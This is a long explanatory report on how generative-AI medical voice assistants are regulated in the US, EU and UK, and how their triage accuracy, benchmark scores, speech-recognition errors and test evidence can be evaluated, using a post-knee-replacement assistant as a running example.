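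On 18 August 2026, the FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October. The agency says on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The fullest public summary comes from a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts:

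- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs someone towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. The potential harm can matter more than how independently the software acts. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

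In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. Functions for patients may rank higher on the consequences axis because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, since a call that begins with general information can turn into advice.

The amount of evidence a company needs would depend on the function's place on the grid. The company would first run large numbers of tests on the finished product, not on the LLM alone. The FDA suggests ten areas for these tests, covering safety, clinical skill, performance across different people and conditions, and ability to carry out tasks with other software. The differences it wants companies to examine include accents and dialects. Testers would check whether the assistant recognises an emergency as it develops and whether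 it reassures people too readily. They would also count unnecessary escalations, so an assistant that sent every caller to hospital would fail.

The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The FDA lists five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Run it alongside real care while hiding its output from staff and patients.
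3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge how it handled real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The first two approaches work better for software that analyzes scans than for software that holds conversations. A recording of a nurse's call can show whether the assistant would have flagged the patient's answers, but not what the patient would have said if the assistant had asked the questions. For the knee-replacement assistant, the earliest way to test the whole conversation is probably to have actors talk to the assistant over real phone lines.

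Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, asking independent clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and looking for changes in performance over time. Repeating the tests would be especially important when another company supplies the LLM, because that company can make changes to the model that the manufacturer did not plan.

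The FDA proposes a voluntary confidential file in which an LLM's developer could describe its training data, known weaknesses and arrangements for announcing updates. A manufacturer could refer to that file in its own application. The file would not amount to approval of the LLM (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

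A company can't yet use the grid to work out what it must submit. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA does not explain which functions are devices, how the grid corresponds to the three existing classes of device, or what evidence each part of the grid would require. Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years later.

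*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in early November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that their makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

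### Has the FDA authorised any such device?

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI. However, the law firm Steptoe reports that UpDoc describes its diabetes app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

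The disagreement seems to come from what the FDA reviewed. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their clinician. Patients can report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the LLM handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app never mentions a language model. The agency compared UpDoc with an older insulin-dosing system and accepted evidence from software testing and usability studies, without a clinical study. The clearance allows some later changes in advance, but they must not alter the dosing logic. It shows that a company can use an LLM to talk to patients while a regulated calculator sets the dose, but it is little evidence of whether the FDA would let an LLM make the clinical judgement.

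The knee-replacement assistant could use the same design, with the LLM asking the questions and a fixed rule sending every report of calf pain with breathlessness to a nurse. It would still be harder to check than UpDoc, because UpDoc uses a blood sugar number that the patient can confirm, while this LLM would have to recognise that "the stairs finished me off" may mean breathlessness before the rule could apply.

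An assistant that more closely matches the running example is under study. RecovryAI, an American company, is developing it to talk with patients after hip and knee replacements, judge whether their recovery is going as expected and alert the care team if it is not. In March 2026, RecovryAI announced that the FDA had granted the product a breakthrough designation. The designation gives a company earlier and more frequent contact with the agency, but it does not authorise the product or relax the requirements for evidence.

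The company finished the patient phase of its main trial on 31 July, according to Becker's Spine Review's *3 orthopedic practices complete FDA AI study* (2026). RecovryAI reports that 525 patients at three centres had more than 43,200 conversations with the assistant over 15 months. Three surgeons independently review each eligible conversation without seeing the assistant's classification. The main outcome is how often the assistant's classifications and recommendations agree with the surgeons'. At the time of the announcement, the company had not finished the analysis and planned to file a De Novo request later in 2026. It stated that the product had no FDA authorisation and was not on sale for this use.

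The trial is a serious attempt to produce the evidence that most voice assistants lack, but high overall agreement with surgeons would not show whether the assistant catches rare emergencies, which is the most important question. Most conversations about recovery are presumably routine, so the assistant could agree with surgeons nearly every time and still miss the emergencies. If one patient in a hundred developed a clot, the trial would include only about five such patients. RecovryAI has added about 1,500 artificial conversations about unusual and complicated cases, each based on a real one that doctors had reviewed. The assistant's performance on the dangerous cases in that set may be more informative than its overall agreement rate.

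The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets participating companies reach patients before they obtain authorisation. It exempts them from premarket requirements while they collect data from real use, so taking part is not evidence that the FDA has found a product safe and effective. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports.

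### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law also starts with the manufacturer's intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software can be a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict or treat disease in individual patients. The regulation has no general exemption for software that leaves the decision to a professional.

Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in class I. A manufacturer can usually certify class I software itself, but an independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in the higher classes.

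The EU's AI Act generally classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device and needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must then manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, design for human oversight and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It can combine much of this work with the documentation that device law already requires. The hospital's duties include following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

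An assistant can also be high-risk under the AI Act if it is an emergency patient triage system, which the Act lists separately. It is unclear whether routine calls after surgery count as emergency triage, even though some of them will reveal an emergency.

The Medical Device Regulation already applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it also proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the duties apply directly. A company should plan for the 2027 date unless an amendment in force has replaced it.

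In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks first at intended purpose and regulates AI through device law, with no separate AI statute. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that follow older European directives, and these put much software in class I that would be in a higher class under the EU's Rule 11. The MHRA has said it intends to tighten this classification, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation, so the same assistant could need review by a notified body there but not in Great Britain.

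### Three versions of the knee-replacement assistant

The table applies these rules to three versions of the assistant. Their positions on the FDA's grid are estimates because the agency has not classified such a product.

| Version | Current American position | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output | Likely EU position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | Probably enforcement discretion | Low | Limited to serious, depending on the medicine | Outside device law, or class I |
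| Symptom questions passed to a nurse | Probably a device if it flags emergencies | Middle | Severe | Class IIa or IIb; high-risk under the AI Act |
| Advice given directly | A device, though the FDA may not enforce against some simple forms | Middle to high | Severe | Class IIb or III; high-risk under the AI Act |

The first version reminds the patient to do her exercises and take her blood thinner as prescribed. It supports treatment after surgery, so it is not a wellness product. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that coaches or prompts patients in managing their health without suggesting a specific treatment. The reminder must repeat the clinician's instructions exactly. If the LLM words the reminder itself, it could state the wrong dose, and a reminder that seemed to have limited consequences could cause a serious bleed. A fixed message would make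 the low ranking easier to defend.

In the second version, the assistant's place on the grid depends on what the nurse sees. If she reads every answer before anyone decides what to do, the assistant mainly collects information. If she sees only the calls it flags, it performs triage, and nobody supervises its decisions about the other calls.

EU guidance on Rule 11 points to class IIb for an assistant that triages patients for a critical condition. A supplier might argue for class IIa by presenting the assistant as a source of information for the nurse. That argument would be hard to sustain if the hospital relied on the assistant to decide which patients the nurse called. In Great Britain, the older rules leave more room to argue for class I.

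The third version tells the patient directly that her swelling is normal, or that she should go to an emergency department. Under the FDA's January guidance, this version is a device. But the FDA's examples of software covered by its enforcement discretion policy include software that gives users a symptom questionnaire and recommends a suitable type of health care facility. A company whose simple assistant did only this could argue that the policy covers it. The August paper weakens that argument, because it ranks advice about emergency care for chest pain near the top of the grid. The FDA has not resolved this conflict, and a company whose LLM reassures patients about possible clots would be unwise to rely on the older example.

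Under the EU's rules, an assistant that gives direct advice would be in class III if it in effect diagnosed or treated a condition that can kill. A manufacturer could argue that the assistant belongs in class IIb because it only directs patients to the right care. False reassurance weakens that argument, because a patient who is told that her leg is fine may not seek care at all.

### How much should a company have to prove before sale?

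One argument for lighter regulation is that if nurses can phone only some patients, delaying approval of a competent assistant leaves the others alone with their symptoms. Ken Schmidt, a surgeon who led RecovryAI's trial, says that the need for care after operations is growing faster than clinics can meet it. The Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules, whether too loose or too strict, could delay access and discourage investment.

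Innolitics, a consultancy, wants the FDA to accept less evidence before a product is sold and demand more afterwards. It argues that evidence from before a launch covers one version of a model in one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues as the model and its users change. Its founder has campaigned for this since 2024, and its clients would benefit. The argument is still good for faults that appear only in daily use, such as when nurses gradually stop checking the assistant's work.

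Monitoring is much less useful for rare emergencies. If a hospital performs 1,000 knee replacements a year and one patient in a hundred develops a clot, monitoring would provide only about ten relevant cases a year, and some patients would come to harm while the hospital learned from them. Actors could present the assistant with hundreds of such cases before it called any patients. The hospital might also not notice a missed clot if the patient went to a different emergency department, because its own record would show an uneventful call.

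Monitoring also depends on someone doing it properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards are looser than they should be and that suppliers do not always keep their products working well. MedTech Dive also reported that when the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting of problems, while device companies wanted the agency to use existing rules rather than add requirements. A company that asks for less evidence before sale on the grounds that monitoring will catch problems can't reasonably oppose the duties that would make monitoring reliable.

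Unclear rules also create problems. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, says many companies are building administrative tools to avoid device law until the FDA explains what it will require. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, wants the FDA to lead because the alternatives are a patchwork of rules or a reaction to bad actors. For these companies, a strict but clear standard may be easier to work with than a lenient policy that could change after they build their products.

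Requiring less evidence before sale is easiest to justify for the assistant that only gives reminders in fixed messages, because the company can check every sentence in advance. It is hardest to justify when an assistant gives patients direct advice about symptoms. Before patients depend on that advice, the company should at least have to show how often the assistant misses an emergency in realistic spoken calls. Monitoring can then show whether that result holds in ordinary use, provided the hospital compares the assistant's calls with later emergency visits, including visits to other hospitals.

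## How accurate must the answers be, and how can accuracy be shown?

The main guidelines call for accuracy tests but do not set a maximum error rate. Between them, WHO, the World Medical Association, and the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI ask for validation in the intended use, tests on local patients and clear warnings about known errors.

Kozlakidis, Wootton and Mayrhofer (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, propose that hospitals count safety and fairness incidents per 1,000 clinical interactions and try to cut the number by 30 to 50% within three years. They also want every new version of a model to pass safety tests before release. Some of them work for WHO's cancer research agency, but the article is their own opinion, not WHO policy. Their targets are hard to use as a standard for accuracy. A hospital can halve its incidents and still have far too many, or appear to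 halve them because staff have stopped reporting. Requiring every version to pass safety tests also means little until someone decides what the tests contain.

### Why booking and triage need different thresholds

If a hospital required its assistant to be right 99% of the time, that might be good enough for booking, since staff can usually correct a wrong appointment.

The same figure could be dangerously misleading for calls after surgery. If, for example, one call in a hundred contained a red flag, an assistant that marked every call as routine would be right 99% of the time but miss every clot and infection.

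Measuring the accuracy of triage requires at least two figures. Sensitivity is the share of red-flag calls that the assistant escalates, and specificity is the share of routine calls that it does not escalate. If an assistant with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% handles 10,000 calls, of which 100 contain a red flag, it escalates 95 of the red-flag calls and 990 of the 9,900 routine ones. The nurse receives 1,085 calls, about one in eleven of which contains a red flag, and five patients who needed her do not reach her.

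The right balance between missed emergencies and needless calls depends on how many calls the nurse can handle, what condition the red flag might indicate and how well the hospital does now. Few hospitals know how many red flags their nurses miss by phone, so it is difficult to say whether 95% would be an improvement.

An assistant that both books appointments and asks about symptoms needs a separate threshold for each task.

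### What current models score on health questions

The best-known test of health answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to TechRound. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model. Doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with points for what a good answer should include and penalties for misleading advice. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as closely as doctors agree with each other.

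HealthBench scores rose quickly and then levelled off. In OpenAI's earlier results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3, a later model, scored 59.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, scored 56.9, or 58.3 after adjusting for the length of its answers. Its adjusted score on the hardest conversations was 36.6. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the leading models, beyond which a better model no longer gets a clearly better score.

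OpenAI now recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scores 64.7, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses questions from clinicians, so it is less like a patient's phone call than the test it replaces. On an index from outside OpenAI, Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 58. The index uses different tasks, so that score can't be compared with Astra's.

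Models lose many HealthBench points by leaving out something useful, so a score of 58 does not mean that 42% of the answers are dangerous. On a version restricted to criteria that at least two doctors validated, Astra scores 95.5, and the four earlier models in the same comparison score between 95.1 and 95.6. The 4.5 points Astra loses could be for trivial or grave failings. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, completeness, awareness of context and "appropriate escalation" among the qualities its health tests assess. One average covers them all, so clearer explanations can offset worse escalation.

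An average score also doesn't show how much a model's answers to the same question vary, and a patient, who gets only one answer, might get the worst. When testers put the same HealthBench questions to a model 16 times, its worst answers could score a third below its average, according to TechRound.

Answer length also affects scores. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria on a checklist, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers average 1,760 characters, or roughly 300 words, which would take about two minutes to speak. A phone assistant should not talk for that long without a pause, so its developer will instruct it to give much shorter replies. The published score does not show what is lost by shortening the answers. Scores also depend on the test's settings. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures nearly three weeks after publication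 because it had misconfigured the test.

A model with general medical knowledge may also not know local rules. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested eight models on 986 questions based on 168 articles of Chinese law and regulation on reproduction. A language model wrote the questions, and two specialists in medical ethics removed 136 bad ones. Of the 986 questions, 80 were multiple-choice, and the other 906 described situations, such as a couple seeking donated sperm, and asked for advice.

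The researchers counted an open answer as risky if it was false, contradicted the rules, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning. The share of risky answers ranged from 3.75% for the largest DeepSeek model to 29.91% for a much smaller one from the same company. GPT-4 Turbo gave risky answers 16% of the time. One of the better models gave an answer supporting a couple's plan to use sperm from the wife's brother.

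These rates are less exact than they look because an automated scorer judged the open answers. It was right about 90% and 88% of the time on the two safety measures, so its error rate is higher than the best models' risk rate. Its mistakes could easily explain the difference between the 34 risky answers counted for DeepSeek's largest model and the 43 for Claude 3.7, but the gap between 4% and 30% is too wide to be due to them. Xu and colleagues also describe all the models as poor at citing rules, although by their own count the largest DeepSeek model cited rules in 736 of its 906 answers and GPT-4 Turbo in seven.

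The testing took place between July and September 2025, and newer models may do better, but the right answer will still depend on local rules. For example, hospitals differ on how long patients should take a blood thinner after a knee replacement, so an answer that is correct in most hospitals can still contradict the patient's discharge letter.

### Why a user can choose badly with a model that does well alone

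All these tests end with the model's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) also measured what people decided after reading the answer.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios. In one scenario, a student develops a sudden, severe headache during an evening out. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would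 normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

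Transcripts of the conversations show that the models could not use some of their knowledge because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never gave the rest. A model that had named a relevant condition over 90% of the time when given the full scenario did so in only 66 to 73% of real conversations.

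More information was lost when the models replied. They mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and people had no good way to tell which. The conditions people finally listed were only slightly more accurate than the full set the models had mentioned. The advice could also change with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

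Two common shortcuts in testing, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted this result. Bean and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's scores on medical exam questions and how well people did when using it on the same topics. When they replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people. This weakens the case of any supplier whose main evidence is a large number of simulated calls. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior authors, compared testing with "diverse, real users" to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

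The study is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario and were not in pain or frightened, the conversations were typed, and the three models date from 2024. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of the longest conversations from the study and found that the models let the user lead and rarely asked targeted questions as a doctor would. In one conversation, a participant playing a new mother who was exhausted and breathless and had nearly fainted asked whether her situation was urgent. The model replied that judging this would require a comprehensive understanding of her symptoms, but didn't ask about them.

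The knee-replacement assistant has an advantage because it can ask every patient about breathlessness, even if she doesn't think to mention it. It can also pass her answer to a nurse, so her safety doesn't depend on her picking the right suggestion out of several. An assistant that gives advice directly lacks this protection, so its supplier needs to know what patients did after the call.

### How the format of a test changes the result

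Test results for newer models can depend heavily on how testers ask the question. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that the test caused many of those failures. It required the model to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

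They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own, once in this exam format and once as a message a patient might type. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages. For some models, the gap was much larger in a closer test of one case, a severe asthma attack. GPT-5.2 picked the emergency option in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could reply in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

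The criticism is convincing, but it does not show that the models are safe. An accuracy of 70% in the more favorable format still leaves three answers in ten wrong. With the exact prompts from the original study, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of a diabetic emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to ChatGPT Health, and they used LLMs to write the scenarios and to judge the free-text answers. No patient took part, and no model could ask a question and receive a reply. A hospital should therefore test the whole product in the form that patients will use. If the assistant has to sort each call into a fixed category for the nurse, that step needs testing too, because a model may give the patient the right advice and still choose the wrong category.

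### How to design a test

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) says that evaluating an LLM ultimately means answering familiar questions, such as what the study is meant to find out, what counts as the right answer and whether there are enough cases. For the knee-replacement assistant, the main question might be whether it escalates a call containing a red flag while the patient is still on the line.

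Test cases should resemble the calls the assistant will get, including calls with patients who play down their pain, wander off the subject or have a daughter answering for them. A random sample of calls shows how the assistant does on a typical day but contains few emergencies, so testers have to add dangerous cases and report results for the two sets separately.

Past calls are one source of test cases. An expert consensus published in 2025 covers this kind of retrospective evaluation, in which a team runs a model on cases that have already happened. The great advantage is that the hospital already knows the outcomes. It can check which patients turned out to have a clot and what they said on the phone the day before. Recordings can't test the questions the assistant asks, so the hospital still needs live calls with actors.

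Before the first test call, surgeons and nurses should write down what counts as a critical failure, meaning an error that could cause serious harm. Their list might include:

- failing to escalate calf pain with breathlessness;
- stating a dose that is not in the discharge letter;
- telling a patient to stop taking her blood thinner;
- promising that a nurse will ring when nobody has alerted one.

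This document should also cover borderline cases. For example, the team should decide before testing whether the assistant must escalate when a patient says she is "a bit puffed", or may ask another question first. Otherwise, once the results are in, a supplier with a launch date to meet has a strong incentive to call a missed case ambiguous.

Clinicians then score the calls without knowing which version of the assistant handled them. The raters in the study by Amelung and colleagues did not know which model was used or whether the participant later chose correctly. Hiding the outcome matters because people judge a conversation more harshly when they know it ended badly. Mixing in transcripts of calls by nurses would give the hospital the comparison with nurses that it lacks, although an experienced rater may guess which calls the nurses handled.

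At least two clinicians should score each call independently, so that the hospital can see how far they agree. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had nine physicians assess 2024 models' answers to 212 everyday health queries, and reported that about 76% were accurate. Only one physician saw each answer, so the study can't show how often a second would have disagreed. The figure also depends on the researchers' threshold for accuracy, which was a validity score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, labelled "average".

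Raw agreement can mislead when failures are rare. If two raters each marked a random 1% of calls as unsafe without listening to any, they would still agree on about 98% of calls. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for these two raters.

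Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. The two LLM judges that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used agreed on 94.7% of answers (kappa 0.921), but both were also among the models being tested, and two LLMs may miss the same errors. Automated scoring is useful for reviewing thousands of calls, but clinicians should check every call it marks as unsafe and a random sample of those it passes.

When raters disagree, the reason is often more useful than the agreement score. Amelung and colleagues found that one rater had treated a model's empty reply as a technical fault, while the other had called it hostile. They discussed the difference and wrote more detailed criteria. Similarly, if two nurses disagree about whether a call needed escalating, the hospital's protocol may have a gap.

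The severity of errors should be reported separately from average quality. In the overall score that Xu and colleagues calculated, a risky answer lost one point and a safe one could gain up to four, so one excellent answer could offset four dangerous ones. They also reported the risk rate, which avoided the worst of this problem. A hospital should ask for the number of critical failures and a description of each before it looks at the averages for clarity and courtesy.

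Outsiders can't judge a test unless the write-up lets them reconstruct it. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under its 12 items, researchers report details such as which model and version they used, how they worded and submitted their questions, how they judged the answers and how they chose the sample size. A bad study can still follow CHART, but readers will be able to see what is wrong with it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could examine the claim about ChatGPT Health because the original researchers had released their prompts.

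### What a clean test record proves

An assistant that completes 3,000 test calls without a critical failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. How high that rate could be depends on the number of test calls.

If each call fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* calls all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no calls fail, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which all *n* calls would succeed only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 calls with no failures, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

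Vocca handles more than a million calls a month, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean more than 1,000 critical failures a month. The test found no critical failures and doesn't show that the rate is that high, but it can't rule out any rate below 0.1%.

The evidence is weaker for red flags, because most of the 3,000 calls contained none. If 1% of the calls contained a red flag, only 30 tested whether the assistant could detect one, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/30, or 10%. A million calls with the same mix would include 10,000 red flags, and a 10% miss rate would again leave 1,000 patients without help. Suppliers will naturally prefer to quote the 0.1% limit, which expresses the same possible failures as a share of all calls.

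The table gives the upper limit on the miss rate for different numbers of red-flag cases, including what happens if the assistant misses one.

| Red-flag cases in the test | Upper limit if it misses none | Upper limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses no more than 1% of red flags, a supplier needs to test it on about 300 red-flag cases and have it catch every one. Collecting that many from ordinary calls would take around 30,000 calls, so actors will have to simulate most of them. The supplier should also fix the number of cases in advance, because testing until the assistant catches 300 in a row is much weaker evidence.

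All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and test cases often aren't. If the 300 calls consist of 30 scenarios, each run ten times, the repeats add less information than new scenarios would, because an assistant that understands a scenario once will probably understand it again. A standard approximation divides the number of calls by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *r* at 0.5, the 300 calls count as about 55 independent calls, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%. With *r* at 1, they count as 30, and the limit goes back to nearly 10%.

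*r* can't be estimated from a test without failures, so a cautious buyer will count distinct scenarios rather than calls. Many large totals shrink when counted this way. The 1,275 exam-format trials by Fraile Navarro and colleagues came from 17 scenarios, and RecovryAI's 43,200 conversations came from 525 patients, many of whom presumably said much the same thing from one day to the next.

Cases can also be too similar without being repeats. If one person writes all the scenarios, or an LLM rewords a handful of them, every patient may say "short of breath" and none may say "the stairs finished me off." No formula can correct for phrases missing from the test. A supplier should still run repeats to check whether the assistant catches the same red flag every time, since a model can answer near-identical messages differently, but it can't count them as new patients.

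### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of fourteen models on medical exam questions, treats its saved outputs as the only lasting record, because companies can change or withdraw the models they host without notice. A hospital should likewise keep the transcripts from its tests, and its supplier should rerun the critical cases after every change to the model, the standing instructions or the speech software.

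An update can leave the assistant's average score unchanged while changing which cases it gets wrong. For example, a new version might handle two cases that the old one got wrong and fail on two that it got right. Comparing the versions case by case shows these changes. The supplier should also hold back some test cases that its engineers never see, because once they have adjusted the assistant to pass a particular case, passing it again is weak evidence that it will answer the next patient correctly.

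Medicine changes too, even if the software stays the same. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,709 revised medical recommendations. It measured separately whether a model recognised that a recommendation had changed and whether its answer fully took the change into account. If a hospital shortens its course of blood thinners from five weeks to two, it can test its assistant by having an actor phone as a patient in her third week after surgery and ask whether she should still be taking the tablets. Asking the assistant whether it knows about the new policy is a poor test, because it could recognise the change and still give the old advice.

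## What can go wrong between what the patient says and what the patient understands?

Tests that use typed text leave out two steps of a phone call. Speech recognition has to transcribe the patient's words correctly, and the patient has to understand advice that she hears only once. An error in either step can harm her even if the LLM reasons well.

### Misheard medicines, numbers and negations

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words the person said. All errors count equally, so dropping "um" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

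*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) points out that a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug. Transcripts can also get numbers and negations wrong. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, which the transcript changed to three or four steps. Another patient's intense pain had lasted two hours, but the transcript said two days. A third patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript left out "don't", one word in a sentence of fifteen.

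The researchers added noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic to recordings of 272 acted consultations. A speech recogniser transcribed each version, and an LLM turned the transcript into a clinical note with a level of urgency. The mildest noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but it doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% to 27.2%. Other people talking in the background did far more harm, making two-thirds of the notes unsafe even at the lowest volume tested.

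These figures probably overstate the danger for a voice assistant. The software in the experiment writes notes for doctors, so it can't ask patients to repeat themselves, and another LLM judged which notes were unsafe. The mildest noise also left the level of urgency unchanged in 93% of consultations. But in around 3%, office, cafeteria or traffic noise made the LLM underrate the urgency of a case it hadn't underrated from the clean recording. If the knee-replacement assistant made the same mistake, a nurse might never call the patient.

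Word error rate is a poor guide to danger in real calls too. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 patient remarks that speech recognition had got wrong. Of the 298, 123 came from 21 live calls by Dora, Ufonia's LLM-based assistant, which checks on patients after cataract surgery. The rest came from mock appointments with family doctors. Two clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most would not have, and word error rates did little to identify those that would. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the remarks (kappa 0.54), so even experts often differ over whether an error matters. The researchers studied only remarks that contained errors, so their results can't show how often dangerous errors occur in ordinary calls.

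A hospital should therefore ask for separate error rates for the items that matter most. Behling's tool counts mistakes in a fixed list of 19,373 terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It would catch the wrong blood thinner but not a missing "don't" or "hours" changed to "days", so the supplier has to count those errors as well.

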